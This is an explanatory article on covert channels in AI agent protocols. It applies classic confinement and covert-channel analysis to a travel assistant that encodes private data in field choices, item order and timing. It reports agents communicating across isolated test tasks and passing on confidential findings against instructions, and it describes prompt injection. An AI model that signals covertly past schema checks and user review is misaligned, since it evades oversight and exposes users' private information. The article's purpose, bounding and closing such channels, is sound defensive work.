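# Covert channels between AI agents that communicate through restricted protocols

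## What a restricted protocol leaves open

A covert channel passes information in a way that a system's designers did not intend for communication, or that its security policy forbids. The term comes from 1970s research on programs that leaked information to each other on shared computers. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs that use a language model to search, book, buy and negotiate for a user, often by exchanging messages with other people's agents. An agent can put almost anything into free text, so developers increasingly limit agents to a restricted protocol, a message format that allows only listed fields, each with values from a fixed list or of a set type.

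A restricted message format can keep an assistant from telling a hotel outright why its user is travelling. But the assistant still chooses which permitted values to send, what order to list items in, and when to send the message. If one of these choices depends on private information, anyone who observes the choice and can guess how it depends on that information learns something about it. The sender is the party that holds the private information and could signal it, and the receiver is the party that could read the signal.

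### The confinement problem

The study of such leaks began with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service's owner is entitled to payment but not to the data. Computer systems of the time could keep the service away from files the customer had not shared with it, but they could do little to stop it from leaking the data the customer had given it. Confinement means preventing such a program from passing confidential data to anyone not entitled to it.

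Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data to its owner. The service might remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it might signal through whether a certain file is in use, which the owner's program can check, or vary how hard it works the machine, which slows other programs by an amount that one of them can measure. It might also encode the data in its bill.

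The bill is the most important case for agents because nobody can forbid it. The service's owner needs a copy to collect payment, and the service calculates the amount. If the amount depends on the customer's data as well as on the work done, the owner can learn something about the data from a valid invoice. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form cuts the possible leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty bits can single out one possibility among roughly a million, which is about how many different amounts below $10,000 a bill in whole cents can show.

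To eliminate leakage, Lampson's masking rule requires the customer, rather than the service, to determine everything that goes into the channel. If the channel is the bill, the customer computes it from the owner's published prices, and the service may refuse the job if the sum is wrong, much as firms use purchase orders. For a channel such as machine load, the operating system must also enforce the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down. Enforcement can take substantial resources, so Lampson suggested that customers who will accept some leakage could instead bound the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

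Another rule is that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. When an assistant uses tools from several vendors to make one booking, this rule applies to every call.

Masking works when the customer can do the computation. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, revisits the billing example without that assumption. The billing routine sits inside a program that is impractical to rewrite or certify, and the customer can check only that a bill looks roughly plausible. The customer's only remaining guarantee is a leakage bound, a proven upper limit on how much a receiver can learn about a secret. Here it equals the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. Users of language-model agents are often in this position, because they have nothing like a price list from which to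 recompute the room type or arrival time that an assistant should have picked after a long conversation.

### Where permitted values fit among the kinds of channel

Lampson sorted the examples into three kinds. Storage channels use state that the operating system maintains, such as files and locks, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is allowed to produce, such as the bill. He reserved "covert" for channels that nobody intended for information transfer, such as the service's effect on machine load.

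The US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems required an analysis of covert channels, and the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) described good practice for vendors and evaluators carrying it out. In this later usage, "covert" covers both storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value or state and the other reads it. In a timing channel, the information lies in how long something takes or, in Shmatikov's words, "when something happens (rather than what)" (*0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, university lecture slides).

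An agent's choice among permitted values is closest to Lampson's legitimate channel, a category that the later division into storage and timing channels makes easy to overlook. Shmatikov describes legitimate channels as "declared outputs", and a booking request is one. The designers want the message to reach the hotel, and they approved every value on the list. Only the reason for picking one value over another can be improper, and access controls cannot check reasons. On the broad definition, the misuse still counts as a covert channel because the security policy forbids what passes through it. In the two-part division, the values and their order behave like a storage channel, and the time of sending is a timing channel. An evaluator who looks only for hidden state and odd delays, and accepts the message body as authorised output, will miss most of the problem.

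### Agent protocols and their schemas

Two open standards define much of this traffic. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to software tools such as databases and booking systems. The agent's client program first asks a server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable account of the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call to the server. The server checks the arguments, does the work and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. MCP's main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

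That release made the core of the protocol stateless, so no session links one request to the next. This is much weaker than Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls, because a server can still store data, such as the contents of a shopping basket, under an identifier that it gives to the model. The Model Context Protocol announcement recommends this pattern. Defenders should therefore still treat an MCP server as a program with memory.

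Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Google published it in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the frozen first full version to March 2026 and counts more than 150 supporting organisations. An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities. Another agent sends it a message, and the recipient either answers at once or opens a task. The task moves through listed states such as "working", "completed" and "rejected", and may yield an output. The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and Ghumare points out that in practice the same server does both. The A2A specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate without showing one another their plans, memory or tools. A hotel's agent is therefore in roughly the same position as the service's owner in 1973, as an outside party that receives valid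 outputs and whose inner workings the customer cannot inspect.

Neither A2A nor MCP is a restricted protocol by default. An A2A message can contain text, files or structured data. MCP's usual example, a weather tool, takes a location of type "string", with a note that it should be a city name or zip code, but the field accepts any text. Deployers add the restriction themselves, by writing a tight schema or by placing a firewall between the agents to convert free text into fixed fields.

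Model Context Protocol (MCP) schemas use JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing data. A designer can use it to make a field required, forbid unlisted fields, set a type or maximum length, and list the only values allowed in a field. MCP has since loosened its limits on that vocabulary for tool inputs, so a schema can also combine conditions, for example to allow one value only alongside another. Software can apply the schema while the model is generating, to prevent invalid messages, or check the finished message and reject it if it is invalid. MCP's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and to return structured results that match any output schema they have declared, but it only recommends that clients check those results.

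These rules determine whether a message is permitted, but they leave open which permitted message the sender picks and why, when it sends the message, how many more follow, and whether it sends one at all. A protocol may also leave open the order of items within a message. JSON Schema can forbid repeats in a list, and a designer can specify which value belongs at each position, but a rule that only requires five given values allows them in any order. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for a fixed order in the list of tools that a server returns, but the purpose is to let clients reuse stored copies, not to prevent covert signalling.

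A tool result in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry its content twice, as structured data and as a block of text for older clients. The MCP specification recommends that the text repeat the structured data, but in one of its own examples the text is a loosely worded sentence about the users listed in the structured data. A defender who validates only the structured data therefore leaves free text unchecked. A server can also have chosen arguments copied into the headers of the web request, where gateways along the route can read them, so the addressee is not the only possible receiver. The specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data.

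### A travel assistant and a hotel agent

In a small example, we can count the choices that a restricted protocol leaves open. A travel assistant is looking for a room for a user and sends messages to a hotel's agent. The user has told the assistant in confidence the most she would pay and that she is travelling for medical treatment. The protocol allows only one form of message.

| Part of the message | What the protocol fixes | What the assistant chooses |
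|---|---|---|
| Room type, price band, arrival window | Four permitted values for each field | One of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations |
| Amenities | The same five in every message: wifi, breakfast, parking, lift, gym | One of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders |
| Sending time | Eight slots of one minute each | One of 8 slots |

Every message that passes the schema looks harmless, and there are 64 × 120 × 8 = 61,440 distinguishable ways to send one.

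Some of these choices give the hotel information it needs, such as the room type. The price band reveals something about the user's budget, which no protocol can avoid if the hotel is to make a sensible offer. In such fields, the defender has to separate what the task requires from what the assistant adds, which can be hard. The order of the amenities is much simpler to handle, because the five amenities never change and the hotel's answer does not depend on their order. If the order varies with anything confidential, it leaks information without benefiting the user. The sending time is an intermediate case, because the message has to be sent at some point but seldom in one particular minute.

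### Bits, entropy and capacity

A choice among N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so a field with four values carries 2 bits and a choice among eight time slots carries 3. The bits from independent choices add, so two four-valued fields, which have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, carry 4 bits.

Possible values are rarely equally likely, and entropy accounts for this. It measures the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Suppose 70 per cent of the assistant's users want a double room and 10 per cent want each of the other three types. The entropy of the room-type field is then about 1.36 bits. This is less than the 2 bits for four equally likely types because the hotel could guess the answer most of the time.

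Leakage is the drop in uncertainty about a secret S when the receiver reads a message M. The receiver's uncertainty is the entropy H(S) before reading M and H(S|M) afterwards. The difference, I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M), is called mutual information. It is zero when the message is statistically independent of the secret, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either.

A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its input and output that any way of using it can achieve, so it can exceed the entropy of ordinary traffic. Honest use of the room-type field carries 1.36 bits, but the field's capacity is 2 bits because a covert sender need not follow travellers' usual preferences. A defender who treats the entropy of normal traffic as the limit will underestimate how much the field can carry.

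Noise reduces the channel's capacity but does not close it. If network delays sometimes push a message into the neighbouring minute, the hotel's agent misreads some sending times, and the time slot carries less than 3 bits. For comparison, a two-valued signal that arrives wrong one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per use, against 1 bit without errors. Lampson had already pointed out, about machine load, that as long as the effect is not zero, suitable coding gets the information through reliably, though more slowly.

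A low leakage figure does not prove that a protocol is safe. Revealing whether a trip is for medical treatment takes at most one bit, and Schroeder de Witt uses examples like this to argue that a small leak can do great harm.

### Harms, causes and the question of intent

The more obvious of the two harms is disclosure, in which information that the user entrusted to the assistant reaches the hotel, which can then raise its price or treat her differently. The other is collusion, in which agents coordinate against the people they act for or against a third party. For example, the agents of two competing hotels might keep prices high by signalling to each other through permitted bids. Such signals may convey only a proposal, a threat or an acceptance, without revealing any user's secrets. Limiting what the hotel can learn about the user's budget therefore does not directly protect against collusion,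 although both harms need a channel with some capacity.

Either harm could be deliberate, but disclosure in particular can often result from carelessness. Suppose an assistant lists the amenities in the order the user mentioned them, with the lift first. The hotel can now guess what matters most to her, although neither side meant to communicate it. This is a side channel, a leak through observable behaviour that nobody is deliberately using to send information. A restricted protocol is most effective against carelessness because it removes the remarks field, where an obliging assistant would have explained everything, but some careless leaks, like this one, remain possible.

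An agent may also follow instructions hidden in outside text, such as a hotel's web page or a tool's result, as if they came from its user. This attack is known as prompt injection. The model doesn't need an aim of its own, because whoever wrote the text wants the information, decides what to ask for and knows how to read the reply.

Finally, in deliberate signalling, the agent itself chooses among permitted messages to inform the receiver. Developers and researchers have observed agents signalling where they should not. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reported that agents assigned to probe the boundaries of the company's test environment communicated across tasks that the company meant to keep isolated. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that paired agents passed on a confidential finding against their instructions in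 games that rewarded their joint success.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". This should catch an assistant that is about to write out a diagnosis, but it will do little about a valid request that hides information in the order of five amenities, because the user would see nothing to object to.

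Analysts of secure operating systems did not wait for evidence of deliberate signalling before spending money on defences against it. Lampson wanted to guarantee that no program could leak information once confined, and that guarantee had to cover malicious programs. Evidence would also have been slow to arrive, because customers can see wrong outputs from a service that does its job badly, but a service that leaks generally leaves no sign.

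Analysts of military systems also had a specific adversary in mind. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes channels exploited by Trojan horses, which are untrusted programs that malicious users have written or smuggled in. One Trojan horse runs where it can read secret data and sends that data through the channel. Often a second, with lower clearance, reconstructs the data at the other end. The channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly. Under those conditions the analysts had no reason to investigate any particular program's motives, so they assumed the worst sender and measured the channel.

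The same approach suits agents, whose intentions are far more disputed. A capacity bound is a property of the channel, as Schroeder de Witt notes, and holds whether or not the sender is strategic. A bound calculated for the most determined sender also covers careless and misled assistants, so defenders can use it without first deciding whether a language model can intend anything. But assuming such a sender overstates what an ordinary agent leaks, perhaps by a wide margin, and a defender may accept delays and lost flexibility to stop a sender that does not exist. The cause of a leak also still matters when choosing a remedy. Screening outside text, for instance, helps against prompt injection but does not stop an assistant from copying its user's word order.

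## Finding the channels

A defender has to list the channels in a protocol before measuring or closing them. The National Computer Security Center describes each entry as a variable, along with the operations that can change it and those that let another party observe it. The order of the amenities in the travel assistant's requests is one such variable. The assistant sets the order by writing a request, and the hotel's agent observes it by reading the request.

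Checking a system's access rules, which control who may read or write each file, can miss covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental kernel, the core of an operating system, obeyed its access rules. The kernel's designer then explained that a program handling secret data could still signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. The proof did not rule this out because it covered access to protected objects, which did not include the quota.

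Analysts therefore developed methods that trace how information flows instead of checking permissions. These methods all start from the system's manuals, its source code or a formal specification (a mathematical description of what the system does). They identify potential channels, and the analyst then has to find out which are real by looking for a sequence of events in which information could pass.

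### Tracing information through a program

Dorothy Denning's lattice model (1976) assigns every variable in a program to a security class and defines which classes information may flow between. The classes form a lattice: they are partly ordered, and any two classes A and B have a lowest class above both, written A ⊔ B, and a highest class below both. For the travel assistant, the classes could be sets of facts about the user: the empty set, {budget}, {health} and {budget, health}. Information may flow from one class to another only if the second set contains the first. A value computed from the budget and the diagnosis belongs to {budget} ⊔ {health} = {budget, health}, so the program may not put it in a field that the policy clears only for {budget}.

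The analyst, or a software tool, goes through the program statement by statement. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so the class of a must be at least as high as that of b. Information can also flow without being copied. Suppose a program lists the lift first if the trip is medical and wifi first if it is not. The order reveals the purpose of the trip, so its class must be at least as high as that of the purpose. Combining these conditions along each path through the program gives a set of formulas. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs, then tries to prove them. The analyst gets a list of the formulas it could not prove, each of which may indicate a channel.

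Most of the illegal flows reported by information-flow analysis tools did not cause covert channels. An analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure computer, left 68 formulas unproven, and according to the National Computer Security Center, only 14 of these flows caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a specification of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. One reason is that the tools ignored the conditions under which a flow could occur. In Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix-like system Xenix with stricter access rules, such a tool would flag a variable belonging to a message queue, although the code reached that variable only after security checks that blocked every illegal case. Many internal variables also have no fixed security class, because the proper class depends on which program is using the system at the time.

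The lattice also cannot express partial disclosure. A policy can either allow or forbid information about the budget in the price-band field. It cannot allow the hotel to learn the band but not the exact figure.

### Comparing what an observer would see

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer (1982) modeled a system as a machine that accepts inputs from several users, changes its internal state and returns outputs. They defined noninterference to mean that one user would receive the same outputs even if another user had never entered anything.

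Formally, let X and Y be two users, and let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Let Y(w) be the output that Y receives for that last input, and let w/X be what remains of w after deleting every input from X. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

The condition covers the whole history of inputs. If an assistant with a long memory hears about a diagnosis in March and picks a different arrival window in June because of it, the condition fails, even if every message in between was unaffected.

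Nobody can check every possible history, but Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem (1984) reduces the task to checking single steps. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y gets the same output from both for the same input, and every further input takes them to states that are also Y-equivalent. By the theorem, X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X takes each state to one that is Y-equivalent to it. In practice, the analyst sorts the state variables into those Y may see and those Y may not, and must then prove that hidden variables never affect visible ones, that Y's outputs depend only on visible variables, and that X's inputs leave the visible variables unchanged.

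This method requires a formal specification, or possibly source code, that shows the system's states and how it moves between them. The analyst either proves that the described system has no such channel or finds a step where the proof fails. A failed step may reveal a channel, but it may also be a false alarm. Millen points out that false alarms return when the analyst divides the variables badly. The National Computer Security Center considered the method best suited to proving that trusted programs are isolated from each other, and less suited to kernels with many shared variables.

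Noninterference is the right standard for some parts of the travel assistant's message and too strict for others. The order of the amenities should not depend on what the user has told the assistant in confidence. But the price band has to reflect the user's budget, so even a well-behaved assistant would violate noninterference there. The definition also assumes that the inputs fully determine the outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an analyst would have to compare the probabilities of different messages, as tests based on noninterference do.

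Rushby (1992) studied a version of noninterference for policies in which A may affect B and B may affect C, but A may not affect C directly. A defender could use it to require that the budget reach the hotel only through a small program that converts it into a band. A proof that the system meets this requirement would rule out other routes but would not show how much information the program lets through.

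### The shared resource matrix

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a method that needs neither a formal specification nor a security class for each variable. An analyst can apply it to requirements written in English, a specification or code, and repeat it as the design becomes more detailed. Millen recalls that people preferred it to the flow-analysis tools, partly because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though they were advised not to.

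Kemmerer's example is a small system in which processes, or running programs, open files to read them and lock files to change them.

The first step is to list the attributes of every resource that more than one process can read or change. Each attribute of a file is listed separately, because one process may be able to see the file's size while another can tell only whether it is locked. In the example, a file's attributes include its contents, whether it is locked, which process locked it and which processes have it open. The attributes become the rows of the matrix, and the system's operations, such as reading, writing, locking and opening a file, become the columns.

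In the second step, the analyst marks each cell with R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" suggest a read, while "set" and "replace" suggest a modification. A program reads an attribute implicitly when the attribute's value determines which path the program takes, even if the program never copies the value.

The third step, the transitive closure, adds indirect reads. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of the active user, and a second operation reads only that record. The second operation might reveal something about the passwords, so it needs an R in the password row. Whenever an operation reads an attribute, the analyst finds every operation that modifies that attribute and copies their Rs into the reading operation's column. The analyst repeats this until no new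 entries appear.

In the final step, the analyst tests the candidates. Only rows with both an R and an M can contain a channel. A usable storage channel must then meet four conditions:

- The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can force the attribute to change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- Some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps events in the right order.

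For a timing channel, the second condition is that both parties have a time reference, such as a clock, and the third is that the sender can vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change.

The analyst gives each candidate one of four labels. Three rule it out: the two processes already have a legal way to communicate, the receiver gains no useful information, or the sender and receiver are the same process. Any other candidate is labelled a potential channel. In Kemmerer's example, the two attributes that provide potential channels are whether a file is locked and which processes have it open. A process may be allowed to write to a file but not read it. If its attempt to lock the file fails because a reader has the file open, it learns about that reader, and information has passed in a direction that the access rules forbid.

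Kemmerer and his colleagues applied the method to the design of a secure link between a computer and a network, and redesigned the system after finding several storage and timing channels. He claimed that the matrix gives analysts more assurance that they have found every channel, but does not guarantee it.

### Two methods on one design

*An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System* (Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues, 1987) applied noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the same formal model of the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell design for a computer that would hold data at several levels of secrecy.

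*ECS 235B, Lecture 23* (2019), a set of university slides, explains that the proof of noninterference failed at the operation that creates objects such as files. A program could create an object only if no object of that name existed. Two states of the machine might differ only in that one contained a secret object. A program with low clearance could not read that object, so the two states looked the same to it. But if it tried to create an object of the same name at its own level, it would succeed only in the state without the secret object. The machine gave no error message, but the program could try to use the new object afterwards and so learn whether the secret one existed.

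The analysts filled in the matrix by hand from a flow analysis of the model and then took its transitive closure. They found two channels, one through an object's assigned level and the other through its assigned type. They had used the failed proof to find the operation at fault, and they used the matrix to find these attributes.

In a companion paper, *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987), Haigh and Young showed that the machine's abstract model satisfied their own formulation of noninterference. So a defender who is offered a proof of noninterference needs to check which model and definition it covers.

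Both methods took a lot of work to apply to a full system. Six years later, the National Computer Security Center still knew of no automated tools for noninterference that could handle a system of significant size, and warned that doing the work by hand might be impractical. The slowest part of the matrix method was filling in the cells from source code, which also had no tool and left room for human error. Timing was also hard to analyze with noninterference because its techniques deal with the security levels of objects, so an analyst would somehow have to make the order of events an attribute of those objects.

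### From attributes to working channels

Kemmerer relied on the analyst's imagination to find a sequence of events that works, which is the last of the four conditions. Covert flow trees, which Kemmerer and Phillip Porras introduced in 1991, make that search systematic. The analyst first lists which attributes each operation reads, modifies and returns to its caller. The goal at the top of the tree is for one party to modify a given attribute and another to recognise the change. The two branches below it contain the operations that could make the change and the ways to notice it.

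A receiver can detect a change in an attribute directly, through an operation that returns the attribute, or infer it from a second attribute that the first has influenced. In the example in *ECS 235B, Lecture 23*, a program can check whether a file is locked, or it can try to open the file and then check whether it is open, which depends on the lock. Each inference starts a new search on the second attribute, and the analyst limits how often the tree may repeat a loop. The analyst then checks whether each sequence of operations in the finished tree is legitimate.

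Trees and matrices omit whatever is missing from the description they are built from. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix built from the Xenix manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of three variables and a third of them for another.

C.-R. Tsai, Virgil Gligor and C. Sekar Chandersekaran (1990) worked from the Secure Xenix source code. They looked for kernel variables that an ordinary user's program could both alter and view. A variable counted as viewable only if the program could tell at least two of its states apart, either from a returned value or indirectly, such as from an error. They also had to work out which names in the code referred to the same variable. They applied the security policy only after they knew which users' data could reach each variable, and so avoided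 many of the false alarms that fixed security classes had caused.

A variable that a program could alter was not always usable as a covert channel. In Secure Xenix, for example, starting a new process raises a count in the table of open files but does not take up a new entry, so a receiver watching for free entries would see no difference. The channels that worked were of two types. In one, the sender uses up a shared resource and the receiver finds it unavailable. In the other, the sender changes the resource's status without using it up, and the receiver checks that status.

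The work on Secure Xenix took two programmer-years and identified exactly where in the code each channel arose. A defender would later add delays or log use of the channels at those points.

### A matrix for the travel assistant

The travel assistant's protocol is small enough to analyse by hand. The analysis needs only three operations: the assistant makes a request, the hotel's agent answers with an offer or an error, and other travellers' agents check which rooms are free. After an error, the assistant may try again. Suppose also that the hotel holds a room of the requested type for a few minutes after each valid request. Other agents then see one fewer room, so the holds are state that the agents share.

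In the matrix below, R and M mark direct reads and modifications, and a small r marks an indirect read added by the transitive closure.

| Attribute | Assistant makes a request | Hotel's agent answers | Another agent checks availability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's confidential details | R | r | r | Source of the secret, not a carrier |
| Field values | M, r | R | r | Partly needed, partly a potential channel |
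| Item order | M, r | R | r | Potential channel |
| Message length | M, r | R | r | Nothing new for the hotel |
| Sending time | M, r | R | r | Potential timing channel |
| Retries and errors | R, M | R, M | r | Potential channel in both directions |
| Rooms on hold | r | R, M | R | Potential channel to other agents |

Only nine cells contain a direct read. The closure adds twelve indirect reads, after which every operation reads every attribute, including the user's confidential details. For instance, another traveller's agent indirectly reads the user's diagnosis. The assistant knew the diagnosis when it wrote the request, the hotel's agent changed the holds after reading the request, and the other traveller's agent reads the holds.

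Some of these indirect reads are false alarms. A hold depends on the room type, not on the order of the amenities, so nobody can learn the order from the hold. The row for field values combines three fields, and splitting the row would show that the price band does not affect the hold either.

Kemmerer's test needs one change to suit agents. Applied literally, it would find no covert channel anywhere in the message, because the assistant and the hotel's agent are allowed to communicate directly and so appear not to need one. Millen classifies such legitimate channels separately, as information hiding. For agents, the analyst has to ask whether each attribute is allowed to depend on each confidential fact. For example, the room type is allowed to depend on how many people are travelling, but the order of the amenities should not depend on any confidential fact, so it is a potential channel.

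The hotel learns nothing new from a message's length, as long as ordinary software writes out every message in the same way, because the hotel already reads the values that determine the length. Somebody on the network who sees only encrypted traffic may have no information except length and timing.

Errors can reveal hidden state even when they are truthful. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of Unix, which does not remove a directory unless it is empty. A user who cannot see inside the directory can learn from the error whether it contains anything. Multics, an earlier operating system, removed directories that were not empty, so it did not have this channel. In the booking protocol, the assistant learns something about other guests from an error reporting that no double rooms are free. The hotel's agent could also return this error when double rooms are free, and the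 assistant would have no way to check.

If the assistant sends several requests, their order is an attribute too, so it may be unclear whether sending time creates a storage channel or a timing channel. *ECS 235B, Lecture 23* discusses an older channel in which the receiver looked only at the order in which a disk completed two reads. It counts as a storage channel on the usual definition because it involves no clock, but a receiver with a clock could learn the same thing from how long the reads took. An analyst can avoid the dispute by testing every row against the conditions for both types of channel.

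The fourth condition eliminated some candidates in older systems, where the sender and receiver needed a way to tell each other when a signal was ready. In an agent protocol, the receiver can tell when each message arrives, so this condition will eliminate few candidates, and careless leaks don't require coordination.

### Missing rows and unreadable models

The method misses any channel that uses a resource left out of the matrix. The matrix above has no column for the network observer, and nothing in the method would alert an analyst who had forgotten one. It also has no rows for the hotel's limit on requests per minute, the monthly bill, or logs that a third company can read.

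Such omissions also affected careful work on operating systems. Analysts who compared the SCOMP specification with its code found that a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This included code for performance monitoring, audit and debugging. The developers had considered it irrelevant to security, but it could still contain variables that programs shared. Kemmerer noted that a limit can also create a channel that the design does not show. For example, if the list of processes reading a file has a fixed length, it can overflow, and another process may notice the resulting error.

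An analyst can also miss a channel by dismissing it too early. On the Multicians website, a Multics engineer recalls telling a colleague in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, the colleague showed him two processes exchanging typed phrases at teletype speed, using the time it took to fetch pages of a public file.

Two agents that use the same hosted model may also share processors, queues and stored results from earlier work, any of which can affect how quickly each gets a reply. The National Computer Security Center observed that some channels appear under any specification as long as programs share hardware. Kemmerer's method also assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time, whereas agents run at the same time on many machines. An analyst who uses the matrix for agents therefore has to consider overlapping operations, such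 as two requests competing for the last room.

A language model poses a different difficulty. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and it has no source code that an analyst could read to learn why it chose one value over another. Denning's method would help little, because the calculation that produces each word generally draws on all the text the model has received so far. A strict analysis would conclude that every choice may depend on every confidential detail in that text.

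The National Computer Security Center regarded running untrusted applications on a trusted base as a main purpose of secure systems, and considered it impractical to bring every suspect application inside that base. Analysts of operating systems therefore looked for channels in the base, rather than relying on reading the sending application's code, and assumed the worst of the application. Krohn and Tromer took the same approach with Flume, a Linux extension that controls how information flows between programs. They used a noninterference proof to show that Flume lacks certain high-capacity channels to which they considered a rival design inherently susceptible.

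For an agent, the equivalent of the base is the runtime, the ordinary software that passes text to the model, checks its output and sends the message. A defender can read this code and, if it always writes the amenities in the same order, strike out that row without knowing anything about the model. The row stays if the runtime sends the model's list unchanged, even if the model has behaved well so far.

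This is a good answer to the objection that language models are unreadable, but it makes the list of potential channels longer. In Secure Xenix, an analyst could dismiss a suspicious flow after reading the code that prevented it. Nobody can yet do the same for a choice inside a language model, so every choice that the runtime accepts stays on the list. That includes all 64 combinations of field values, even those an honest assistant would choose for good reasons.

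The approach also requires a base that does not depend on a model's judgement. If the firewall between the agents is a language model, it too is an unknown program, and an analyst can rely only on the ordinary checks applied to its output.

The defender also cannot read everything around the agent. The hotel's agent is opaque by design, so the defender has to assume that it observes every attribute of every message that reaches it. The company that hosts the model may not disclose how its queues and stored results work, which leaves the defender with only the documentation. Analysts who relied on the Xenix manuals missed up to half of the operations that mattered.

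## Calculating an upper bound on leakage

Once a defender has listed the potential channels, they can calculate how much information those channels could carry. The simplest upper bound comes from counting the messages that the receiver can tell apart.

### Counting the permitted messages

A choice among N distinguishable messages carries at most log₂ N bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon chose a logarithmic measure partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Adding the second card squares the number of possible contents, which doubles the logarithm.

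The travel assistant's three fields allow 64 combinations, which can carry 6 bits. The five amenities can be listed in 120 orders, which adds log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, and the eight time slots add 3 bits. A message can therefore carry at most about 15.9 bits, and ten messages can carry at most about 159.

To see why this is a limit, let S be the secret and M the message. The mutual information between them is the same in both directions, so I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M) = H(M) − H(M|S). The last term cannot be negative, and the entropy of M is greatest when all N messages are equally likely. So

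I(S;M) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ N.

The bound holds however the assistant encodes the secret. A code is a rule for picking a message, perhaps partly at random, and the hotel can receive at most 61,440 different messages under any rule. A codebook agreed in advance, encryption or a more capable model at either end would not change the bound, so the defender does not need to guess which code a sender might use.

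The number of possible messages also limits how much a message can help the hotel guess a secret. The hotel can make one guess for each possible message, and before the message arrived, none of those guesses was more likely to be right than the hotel's original best guess. A message with N possible values can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most N. If that chance was one in a billion, one of the assistant's messages could raise it to at most about one in 16,000.

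The figure for ten messages still holds if the assistant chooses each message in light of the hotel's earlier replies, because it has only 61,440 options each time. Allowing it to stop early adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, because there are far fewer possible shorter conversations. Retries after an error count towards the ten messages. If the assistant remembers the secret from one booking to the next, the leakage adds up across bookings, so twelve bookings of ten messages each could carry about 1,909 bits.

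The 3-bit figure for sending time is the easiest to get wrong. It depends on ordinary software releasing each message at one of eight fixed moments. If a message could leave at any second in the eight minutes, the hotel could distinguish 480 sending times, which carry 8.9 bits. With clocks accurate to a millisecond and no noise, the figure would be 18.9 bits, more than the fields and the order together. A message schema doesn't restrict sending times, which is one reason to release messages on a fixed schedule.

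Other rules can lower the count. For example, if the hotel sells no suites in the cheapest band, the schema can forbid those combinations. Suppose such rules leave 52 of the 64 combinations. The fields then carry at most 5.7 bits. Adding up the three fields separately would still give 6 bits, which is a valid but looser bound.

### Legitimate content and overlooked channels

The 15.9 bits include everything the message conveys, even what the user wants the hotel to know, because the count covers every message the hotel could receive, whatever the reason for sending it.

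A defender can get a tighter bound by separating out what the task requires. Let T be the booking's requirements. The message reveals I(S;M|T) bits about the secret beyond those requirements. This cannot exceed H(M|T), the uncertainty about the message that remains once T is known. If T determines all three fields, only the order and the sending time can vary, and the bound falls to 9.9 bits.

The defender can subtract a field's bits only if something other than the model sets its value. If the user picks a room type from a menu and ordinary software copies it into the request, the defender can subtract its 2 bits. If the model infers the room type from a long conversation, those 2 bits must stay in the count. The hotel still learns the room type when its bits are subtracted, but the user, rather than the assistant, decided to disclose it.

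The bound fails if the analyst has overlooked a channel, because N must include every difference that the receiver can observe. Suppose each request also carries a reference of twenty letters and digits, which the assistant chooses and which the analyst dismissed as administrative data. That reference could carry 103 bits, more than six times the calculated limit for the whole message. Checking the arithmetic would not expose the error, because the channel is missing from the shared resource matrix or other list on which the calculation is based.

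The bound also depends on who the receiver is. The table below assumes that all requests have the same length, and that a room hold reveals only the room type and when the assistant sent the request.

| Receiver | What it can observe | Most it can learn per message |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent | Field values, order and sending time | 15.9 bits |
| Another traveller's agent | Room type and sending time, through the hold | 5 bits |
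| Someone on the network who sees only encrypted traffic | Sending time | 3 bits |

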